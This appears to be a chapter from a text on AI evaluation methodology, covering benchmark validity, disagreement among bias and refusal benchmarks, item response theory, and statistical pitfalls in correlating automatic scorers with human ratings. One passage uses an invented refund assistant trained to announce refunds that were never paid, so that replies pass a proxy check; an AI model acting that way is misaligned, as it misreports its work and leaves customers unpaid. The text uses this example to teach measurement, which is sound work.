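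Wallach and colleagues use four levels, adapted from political science, to describe how a concept becomes a number. For bias, the levels might look like this.

The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word such as "bias". A biased model might insult a group, guess from stereotypes, recommend loans unequally, or answer less helpfully in some dialects.

The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition of part of this, such as the earlier example of text that demeans social groups. Wallach and colleagues limit that definition to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and add up how often each pattern on their list occurs.

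The *measurement instruments* are whatever does the counting. This could be a classifier, or sociolinguists, members of the three groups or paid crowdworkers, with written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts.

The *measurements* are the resulting numbers. An output that compares older people to animals twice and to a disease once scores 3.

A different choice at the second level leads to a different test of bias. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions that invite a stereotyped guess. In DecodingTrust-Fair, the model predicts people's incomes, and the score reflects gaps between groups. A model could be polite about everyone and still guess from stereotypes, so there is no strong reason to expect the three tests to rank models alike.

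The levels also help people locate a disagreement. Disabled people might object, without reading any code, that the definition's list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find that a bug leaves one of the counts out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. Two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers no precise definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

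To check the result, Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of evidence. Three are Campbell and Fiske's two kinds and Messick's consequences. The other four are whether the measure looks reasonable, covers the concept, confirms things people already know, and predicts something outside itself. None has a fixed passing threshold. For example, scores for demeaning text should correlate somewhat with scores for hostile text, since demeaning text is often hostile, but a very high correlation would suggest that the instrument detects only hostility. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how much validity is enough, though they ask for more when the stakes are high.

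*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen and colleagues, starts with the claim someone wants to make. A good sample of exam questions is fairly direct evidence that a model will do well on mathematics exams, but the claim that it reasons well needs much more support. This approach is close to Kane's, and it is easier to apply than a full nomological network because an evaluator can often narrow the claim to fit the evidence.

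### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

Bean and colleagues looked at how much of this evidence benchmark makers provide. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts then checked by hand, keeping 445. The experts recorded how each paper defined its concept, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

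About 22% of the benchmarks came with no definition of what they measured, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of the remaining benchmarks' definitions contested. Roughly three in five benchmarks therefore had either no definition or a contested one. Nearly half (46.6%) came with no evidence that they measured their concept, and only 35.2% had results that were compared with those of another benchmark for something similar. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

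These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Careful people disagree about whether a definition counts as contested.

The review supports the conclusion that users of the benchmarks it covers often have no published grounds for trusting the label. Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless", because a test can work even if its makers never showed that it does, as many mercury thermometers did before Regnault.

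Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
- Measure only that phenomenon. If the benchmark demands a strict answer format, for example, test separately whether models can produce the format.
- Choose representative tasks. Problems from an exam that forbids calculators have convenient numbers, so they reveal little about arithmetic with awkward ones.
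- Explain the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for *contamination*, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data, by checking for it and keeping some questions secret.
- Use statistics to compare models, as only a small minority of the reviewed benchmarks did.
- Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability in question or for some other reason.
- Justify each step from the definition to the final claim.

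By these standards, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about using it to measure logical reasoning in general, and they think contamination has probably raised scores over time.

### Do tests with the same label agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's idea on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. The 17 capability benchmarks fell into four groups (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization). The 39 safety benchmarks fell into seven, including bias, refusal of harmful requests, and *over-refusal* (refusal of harmless requests).

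The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were so easy that they didn't separate the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, rankings seemed to depend on answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

The researchers calculated the rank correlation between how each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ordered the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, while safety benchmarks often did not. The average correlation within a label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one bias benchmark could be near the bottom of another.

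Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean they are bad. Desai and colleagues stress that two benchmarks may define bias in different but valid ways, and that a safety concept may have parts that don't correlate. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory (2026)* goes further, treating the comparison between safety benchmarks as ill-posed because they target different harms instead of one underlying competence. If that is right, the weak correlations don't show a fault in any single benchmark, but they are a good reason to distrust a claim like "this model scores well on bias" that doesn't name the test.

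Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Excluding summarization, two benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as well, on average, as two with the same label, with a difference of zero to two decimal places. A reasoning benchmark therefore ranked models much as a knowledge benchmark did. Desai and colleagues infer that such benchmarks may not measure distinguishable concepts.

That inference depends partly on the sample. Its open models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to do better at nearly everything. Reasoning and knowledge could be quite separate abilities and still rank the models in the same order, because both improve with size. The researchers acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Their result still shows that scores from such a mixed group of models cannot justify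 the separate labels.

As expected, models that did well on refusal tests tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, which developers built to catch models that refuse too readily. The average correlation was −0.42. The method can therefore detect a real difference between concepts.

### Format, and the case of BBQ

The researchers also looked for the pattern shown in the right-hand column of the invented table. Several bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If the gender scores reflected gender bias, they should agree across two benchmarks more closely than the gender and race scores agree within one benchmark. They agreed much less closely, by 0.72 on average. A model may well have similar levels of race and gender bias, which would explain why the two scores within a benchmark agree, but not why two tests of gender bias disagree.

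Desai and colleagues also used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to estimate how much a shared format and a shared concept each raised the correlation between two benchmarks. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats (multiple choice, free answers scored by exact matching, and free answers scored by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they only separated benchmarks scored by an LLM judge from the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

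The last pair of figures is less striking than it looks, because LLM judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks in this analysis and none of the others. The calculation can therefore hardly separate the effect of the grading method from that of the concept being tested. Campbell and Fiske's design avoids this problem by measuring every concept with every method, which existing benchmarks don't do. The one refusal benchmark not graded by an LLM judge is still informative. It is multiple-choice, and its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks.

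The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can be labeled with the wrong concept. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing when information is missing. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

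Part of that gap could arise because the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any test would fit better somewhere else. But the questions themselves make the explanation plausible, and it matters in practice. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a company could announce less bias when its model had only become better at reading the question. (BBQ also has a separate bias score, which companies report less often.)

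Similarly, DecodingTrust-Fair scores correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14. In this test, the model must predict from a list of attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it loses points for gaps between groups. A model with more knowledge of past income inequality may show larger gaps and score worse.

The sample contains none of the strongest models of late 2026, but the problems do not seem to fade as models improve. When Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately on models from before and after October 2024, the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones. The association between BBQ and reasoning also held in both groups.

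### From whole benchmarks to single questions

An average score conceals which questions a model got right. *Item response theory* uses that information. In its textbook on AI measurement, the Stanford AIMS Lab follows the history of these ideas from the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 to the Danish statistician Georg Rasch in 1960. The simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and says that

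P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

This is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, with a fixed steepness and with questions in place of benchmarks.

Evaluators have to estimate a model's ability from its answers. Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a model gets the two easier ones right and the hardest one wrong. The probability of that result is the chance of success on each of the easier questions multiplied by the chance of failure on the hardest. If the model's ability were 0, the probability would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.32. If its ability were 1, the probability would be 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.47. At an ability of 3 it falls to 0.25, because such a model would probably have got the hard question right too. The best estimate is the ability that makes the result most probable, which is about 1.2. With many models and questions,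 a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together.

In the formula, θ is whatever makes models more likely to get these questions right. That could be reasoning, size or familiarity with the format, and the formula doesn't determine which. It also assumes that a question is equally hard for all models of the same ability, which is false if one developer has trained its model on the answers.

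Desai and colleagues used the formula to check their rankings. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted it once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions. They scored the predictions by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

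| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small but follow the same pattern as the rankings, though individual pairs sometimes differ. The bias benchmark CALM ranks models somewhat like the reasoning benchmark EntityMatching, with a correlation of 0.57, yet using separate abilities for the two raises the AUC for that pair by 0.063. Two tests can rank models similarly even though no single ability explains the answers to both.

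### Extracting several abilities at once

An extension gives each language model more than one ability, usually by replacing θ − *b* with *a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ express how much a question depends on each ability. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the American research institute Ai2, applies this approach to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 did not give the program any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, it found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning.

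Most benchmarks aligned with the concepts they were named after, but BBQ again aligned much more strongly with reasoning than with safety. An earlier factor analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues (2023) had also grouped BBQ with reasoning. Three groups have now found this using different models and different statistical methods, so it is hard to dismiss as an accident of one sample.

Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security, were also more closely related to reasoning. WMDP counts failing to give the dangerous answer as the safe result, so models that reasoned better tended to score worse. A model can get a safe score by refusing or by not knowing the answer. When Desai and colleagues ran WMDP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and they marked refusals as wrong answers. A much weaker model might have got a similar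 score through ignorance, but that score would not show that the model would stay safe if someone later taught it the chemistry.

Ai2 found that other benchmarks combine several signals in a single score. In WildJailbreak, the harmful requests were closer to safety and the harmless ones were closer to general reasoning. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, questions that ask for copyrighted song lyrics aligned much less with safety than the rest. Ai2 does not regard these results as proof that the benchmarks are flawed.

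The number two probably reflects the selection of benchmarks as much as the models, since six of the 16 benchmarks were for reasoning and ten were for safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal" (2026)*, an audit of HarmBench, found that one dimension was too few for that benchmark alone, but the analysis could not show which constructs the extra dimensions represented.

Item response models can be useful without settling such questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also from 2026, reports that 1–3% of the questions are enough to predict how models will perform, based on 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Using so few questions saves a great deal of computing, but a short test that predicts scores on a long one has the same flaws as the long one.

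These methods also may not suit AI at all. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that statisticians designed the standard methods for the conditions of human testing, which AI benchmark data often doesn't meet. Kearns gives some reasons why models are a strange population: companies may release only the ones that did well in internal tests, the population changes quickly, and a model's size affects its scores on most tasks.

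Kearns's own *structured capabilities model* tries to deal with size. Earlier researchers had found one dominant factor behind most benchmark scores, and one pair, Ilić and Gignac, called it "artificial general ability". Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. The structured model therefore lets size influence several underlying capabilities, which in turn influence scores through a more elaborate curve:

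P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

Here β is the difficulty, α is how sharply success rises with ability, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, *c* is 0.25, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Kearns applied the curve to average scores on groups of questions, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

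A conventional linear analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, a kind of semantic intuition (for detecting sarcasm, for example), and keeping track of things over several steps.

Kearns takes this as evidence that size created the illusion of a general factor, but the results do not quite support that. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size split the factor almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have caused the split. All three factors in the structured model still correlate with size.

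Kearns also tested whether the capabilities could predict scores on sets of tasks left out of the analysis. The predictions had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that compresses the scores without allowing for measurement error, and they were more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets. But the errors varied so much between sets that a difference this large could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

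## What does a correlation between a proxy and its target prove?

Much of the evidence about whether benchmarks measure what they are named for consists of correlations, and so does most of the evidence for automatic scorers. A developer runs a scorer on some outputs, collects human ratings of the same outputs, and reports that the two correlate at, say, 0.9. That figure depends on the scorer, but also on which systems the developer included, how many outputs went into each average, and how consistent the raters were, so the same scorer can get 0.9 in one study and 0.5 in another.

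The *Pearson correlation*, r, measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a proxy score, y is the matching target score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% unexplained. (The square also determines roughly how much human labelling a scorer can save.)

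A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version applies Pearson's formula to positions (first, second, third) instead of scores. Kendall's version, τ, is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The water thermometer has a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the mercury one but a rank correlation of exactly 1, because their readings rise in the same order. The drawback of rank correlation is that it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) recounts that the organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, replaced Spearman's correlation with Pearson's in 2014 because Spearman's harshly penalised scorers for swapping systems that were almost equally good.

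### Why similar systems lower the correlation

Evaluators often check a scorer on a wide mix of systems and then use it to choose between a few good ones. The choice is harder than the check, and the correlation falls. Suppose that proxy and target correlate at r across the whole mix, and that the target scores of the good systems are only u times as spread out as those of the mix. Among the good systems, the correlation is

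r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.9 and u is 0.3, r′ is 0.27 divided by √0.2629, or about 0.53.

The correlation is lower among the good systems because the differences between them are smaller, while the scorer's errors are as large as before. If both scores are scaled so that their variance (the square of their spread) is 1, the target accounts for 0.81 of the proxy's variance and the other 0.19 is scatter. Among the good systems, the target's contribution shrinks to 0.81 × 0.3², or about 0.07, but the scatter is still 0.19. The target then accounts for only 28% of the proxy's variance, and the correlation is the square root of 0.28, or 0.53.

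The formula also applies when the spread of models widens. A developer whose scorer correlates at 0.5 with human ratings of similar models could raise the figure to 0.87, without improving the scorer, by adding enough weak and strong models to triple the spread.

Psychologists call this problem *range restriction*, and they usually encounter it when they check entrance exams. A university sees later grades only for the applicants it admitted, so the exam seems to predict grades less well than it would among all applicants. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard correction, which is the formula above solved for r. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the students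 who passed it. AI evaluators are more likely to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a scorer can rank good systems because it can separate them from bad ones.

The formula assumes that the proxy and target have a straight-line relationship, with equal scatter all along the line. Either assumption can fail. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compares LLM judges' scores with participants' own ratings of 64 emotional-support conversations. The overall rank correlation was 0.40, but agreement was better in the upper half of the judges' scale than in the lower half. This pattern is tentative because splitting 64 conversations into several bands leaves few in each. If it holds, the judges would be more useful for comparing good systems, and less useful for comparing poor ones, than the formula predicts.

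Comparing fewer systems doesn't always lower the correlation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a method for grading computer-written reports, gives results for 59 systems and for the 12 that the competing teams had marked as their most important. With only the 12, the method's τ rose by 0.01, and the τ of weaker variants rose considerably. One possible reason is that teams had entered several nearly identical systems, which the weaker variants could not tell apart, so dropping the near-duplicates made the systems easier to rank.

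### One very bad translation system

A single unusual system can affect a correlation more than all the others together. If four systems have proxy and target scores of 71 and 71, 71 and 69, 69 and 71, and 69 and 69, the correlation is zero. If a fifth system scores 60 on both, the averages fall to 68, the products of the distances from the averages add up to 80, and the squared distances add up to 84 for each measure. The correlation is then 80/84, or 0.95. Spearman's correlation rises only to 0.56.

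Mathur and colleagues found real cases of this in the results of the 2019 WMT competition. They looked for *outliers*, systems that people had rated much higher or lower than the rest. Because an outlier distorts the average and the standard deviation, they measured each system's distance from the median instead, and divided it by a typical distance from the median. They removed systems that scored more than 2.5 on this measure, then recalculated the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings:

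| Languages | Scorer | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Finnish | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2 compares the meaning of a translation with that of the original text. Across 22 English-to-German systems, its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, but removing two outliers left no correlation. Most of the drop came from removing one very weak system, to which YiSi-2 had rightly given a low score. The 0.92 therefore showed little more than that YiSi-2 could recognise a terrible translation system. For Gujarati to English, BLEU had rated a poor system too highly, so removing that system raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings. Reporting only the correlation without outliers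 would hide this error.

The organisers of the 2019 competition had noticed that correlations often fell when they looked only at the best systems, and sometimes became negative for the best four. Mathur and colleagues doubted the apparent implication that automatic scores fail on good translations, because correlations across so few systems are very unstable. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human judgements was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, even though the two groups have three systems in common.

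These scorers and translation systems are old, but the same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge tested on eleven strong chatbots and one broken one.

### Single outputs and whole systems

An evaluator can correlate proxy and target scores for single outputs, which gives an *item-level* correlation, or average each system's scores first and correlate the averages, which gives a *system-level* correlation. The two correlations can be very different.

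*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected 2,500 replies from 25 language models to 20 prompts. Three LLM judges rated the replies on five traits, including guardedness (caution and refusal) and deference, and 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same traits. Across those 300 replies, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each model raised the correlations, which then ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness.

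Averaging raises correlations because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose real differences between models contribute a variance of 1 to both the human and the judge ratings, and unrelated errors add 4 to each. The correlation for single replies is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging 16 replies per model divides the error variance by 16, to 0.25, and raises the correlation to 1/1.25, or 0.8, but the judge is still just as unreliable about any single reply.

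Systematic errors don't cancel. In the same study, the judges seem to have treated length as verbosity. Their verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the models' average reply length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how much systematic error matters in translation. When they used BLEU to predict which of two systems people would rate higher, it was wrong for 14.1% of pairs. Consistent bias accounted for 12.7 percentage points of that and chance variation in BLEU's scores for only 0.7, so more test sentences would have helped very little. Wei and Jia treated human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and found that some automatic scores can beat a small number of human judgments at picking the better system.

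A correlation should be measured at the same level as the claim it supports, which means item-level for claims that a particular output is good and system-level for claims that one system is better than another. A company that uses a judge to flag individual conversations therefore needs a high item-level correlation. Contreras's results give some support to using the judges to compare models for guardedness, but very little to using them to decide whether a particular reply is deferential. Even the guardedness correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to include low, middle and high judge scores, which widened the range.

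There are also two kinds of item-level correlation. One pools every output from every system. The other, for which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives a formula, compares the systems' outputs on one task at a time and then averages the correlations over the n tasks:

r_item = (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

X_i and Y_i are the two sets of scores for the systems' outputs on task i, and C is whichever correlation the evaluator prefers. A pooled correlation can be high merely because some tasks are easier than others. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) describes a rule-based checker for AI agents that browse the web. The checker's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.93 with the agents' real success rates, but a useless scorer that gave every agent the task's average success rate would have done at least as well. Comparing systems on the same input removes the useless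 scorer's advantage, and *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) cites evidence from machine translation that it greatly reduces this kind of confounding.

Even a high correlation guarantees little about how well a scorer chooses between systems. Viola calculated the worst possible result of using a scorer to choose the best of K systems on each task, given only the pooled correlation r. The correlation rules out total failure only if 1 − r² is less than about 2.92/K. With 15 systems and a correlation of 0.9, the scorer could still choose, on every task, a system that always fails over one that always succeeds. Viola acknowledges that scorers with ordinary random errors do far better than this.

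### Noise in the ratings

Human ratings contain errors of their own, and these lower the correlation even when the scorer is good. If the errors in the two measures are random and unrelated, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of ratings)

Reliability here is the share of a score's variance that is not random error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the proxy's reliability is 0.9 and the ratings' reliability is 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.59. Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*. It happens because the errors increase the variance of both measures, which is in the denominator of the correlation formula, but don't change the covariance in the numerator, since they are unrelated to each other and to the true scores.

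An evaluator who knows both reliabilities can recover the 0.8 by dividing the observed 0.59 by the square root of their product. This corrects for noise in both the human ratings and the proxy. Correcting for the ratings is fair because their noise is a fault in the check, but the proxy's noise will still be there when someone uses it. Correcting only for the ratings gives 0.59/√0.6, or 0.76, which is the better estimate of how well the scorer's actual output tracks the target.

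The correction can also help us tell whether noise explains a disappointing result. Contreras mainly asked whether models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves predict how they behave. For verbosity, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.40 with human ratings. The ratings were so noisy that the highest correlation to expect was about 0.56, so the corrected figure is 0.71. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14, and the correction changed it only to −0.18. The true relation may be fairly strong for verbosity, but noise can't explain the lack of one for guardedness.

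Corrected correlations deserve some suspicion because they depend on estimated reliabilities. The correction is also valid only if the two sets of errors are unrelated. If raters and an LLM judge both overrate confident writing, this shared error raises the correlation, and the correction raises it further.

### Chains of correlations

Evaluators often have no direct evidence that a proxy tracks the thing they care about most, and may wrongly infer it from two other correlations. A scorer can correlate with human ratings, and human ratings with benefit to users, even if the scorer doesn't correlate with benefit to users.

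Suppose that the proxy correlates at 0.8 with ratings, and ratings correlate at 0.6 with user benefit. Put all three on scales with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and split the proxy P and the benefit B into a part that follows the ratings R and a remainder:

P = 0.8R + 0.6E

B = 0.6R + 0.8F

E and F are the remainders, also with a variance of 1, and neither correlates with R. (The weight on E is 0.6 because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which keeps the variance of P at 1. The weight on F follows in the same way.) The correlation between proxy and benefit is then

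0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 × c = 0.48 + 0.48c

where c is the correlation between E and F. The two known correlations tell us nothing about c, which could be anything from −1 to 1. So the proxy's correlation with benefit could be anything from 0 to 0.96.

The correlation between a scorer's scores and the usefulness of replies could be 0 if the qualities that the scorer rewards more than raters do also make replies less useful. For instance, a scorer might reward confident promises more than raters do, and customers who get confident promises might be slower to check whether their refund arrived.

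If two of the correlations among three variables are a and b, the third lies between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). It must be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. In this example the sum is exactly 1, so the third correlation could be zero. The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves these bounds and shows that the third correlation averages ab over all the ways the variables could be related. Without other information, 0.48 is therefore a reasonable guess, but it is much weaker than either of the other two correlations.

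The actual correlation can fall well short of that guess. In the films that *Paradoxes in Film Ratings* examines, newer films tended to be longer (0.51) and longer films tended to get better ratings (0.32), yet newer films did not get better ratings (−0.15, which could easily be chance). Contreras's study has an example closer to AI evaluation. For responsiveness, models' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings, and the judges' ratings correlated at 0.59 with human ratings. The product is 0.31, but the self-descriptions correlated at only 0.18 with human ratings. With 25 models, that shortfall could also be chance. Still, someone who had checked the questionnaire only against the LLM judges would have greatly overestimated how well it matched human ratings.

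The bound also assumes that all the correlations come from the same population. If the first comes from a study of chatbots and the second from a study of human advisers, the third could fall outside even the range from 0 to 0.96.

### Changing the proxy to change the target

A correlation between a score and its target cannot establish that raising the score will raise the target, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Medicine has a well-known example of this inference going badly wrong.

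After a heart attack, people who often have extra heartbeats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the trial's report, states that only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress were randomised, so the researchers already knew the drugs could improve the proxy in these patients. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the extra deaths were from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

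The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart more than a cause of death, and the drugs had other, dangerous effects on the heart's rhythm. Either would be enough to stop an improvement in the proxy from improving the target. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, warns against extending the result to heart conditions that the trial did not study. That caution is fair, and evaluators need it too, because evidence about one way of changing a proxy may not apply to another.

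Medical researchers call a proxy like this a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome in a trial. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect the outcome only in ways that the surrogate captures. In symbols, the second condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment they had should not change our estimate of their chance of dying. CAST's drugs failed this test. If patients with equally few extra beats had been equally safe with or without the drugs, suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths.

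Training the invented refund assistant to announce a refund in every reply fails the same test. If the assistant pays 70 of 100 customers before the training, and announces refunds to those 70 and 10 others, there is an 88% chance that a customer whose reply passes has been paid. After the training, every reply passes but still only 70 customers are paid, so the chance falls to 70%. Repairing the payment system could leave that chance unchanged or even raise it. A proxy can therefore be a good surrogate for some kinds of change and a bad one for others, and optimising a system directly for the proxy is especially risky.

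Few proxies could meet Prentice's criterion exactly. Checking it also requires an experiment that measures the real outcome, which people use a proxy to avoid. The check is most useful when developers expect to make the same kind of change many times. They can measure the real outcome for the first few changes, then rely more on the proxy for later ones if its meaning stays the same.

### What to report beside the coefficient

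A scatter plot with one point per system makes most problems with range and outliers easy to see. Mathur and colleagues recommend using one because very different patterns of error can produce the same coefficient. In their data, a plot of YiSi-2's English-to-German scores shows a cluster of points and one outlier far away in the corner.

*Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of systems that the scorer puts in the same order as people do. It is easier to interpret than a correlation because evaluators usually want to choose between two systems. In Viola's analysis of 32 sets of translation results, it was also better than the pooled correlation at identifying which scorers led to good choices for each task. But easy pairs can inflate it, just as they can inflate a correlation, so it is best to report it separately for large and small gaps between systems. Mathur and colleagues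 found that when two translation systems differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points, people saw no significant difference in about a quarter of cases, and many published improvements were only 1 or 2 points.

Readers also need to know the spread of target scores among the systems tested. They can then calculate u for the systems they want to compare and estimate how far the correlation would fall.

A confidence interval shows how much the coefficient could be due to the particular systems in the sample. With ten systems, a Pearson correlation of 0.9 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.98. With 25 systems, a correlation of 0.5 has an interval from 0.13 to 0.75. The intervals depend on the number of systems, so rating thousands of outputs does not make up for having few systems. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (Shimorina, 2018) compared automatic and human scores for nine programs that turn data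 into text. Every sentence-level correlation was statistically significant, but at the system level only one correlation between automatic and human scores was. These intervals may be too narrow for AI models, because they assume that the systems are independent, and Contreras points out that models from the same developer share training data and methods.

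## How well do keyword checks, sentiment scores and similarity measures work?

The usefulness of a correlation depends partly on what the scorer computes. Keyword checks, sentiment and toxicity scores, and similarity measures take little compute because they work on the wording of an output. They track a target only as long as the wording correlates with it.

### Extracting and matching answers

An exact-match scorer is meant to measure whether the model got the question right. Usually, the evaluator tells the model to end with a line such as "Final answer: 2.00", and a program extracts whatever follows "Final answer:" and compares it with the stored answer.

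The program can fail a right answer either when extracting it or when comparing it with the stored answer. If a model ends with "so she pays 2.00", the program finds nothing to extract. If it ends with "Final answer: $2", the program extracts "$2" and may reject it because the stored answer is "2.00".

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately pattern matching grades answers from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. A language model labelled each answer right or wrong, and 11 people who independently labelled a sample agreed with it 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching agreed with the language model's labels for 88.8% of multiple-choice answers and 87.3% of mathematics answers. For answers that models had to find in a passage, agreement was only 73.0%, even though the program scored those by word overlap instead of requiring an exact match. Most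 of the mistakes were right answers marked wrong.

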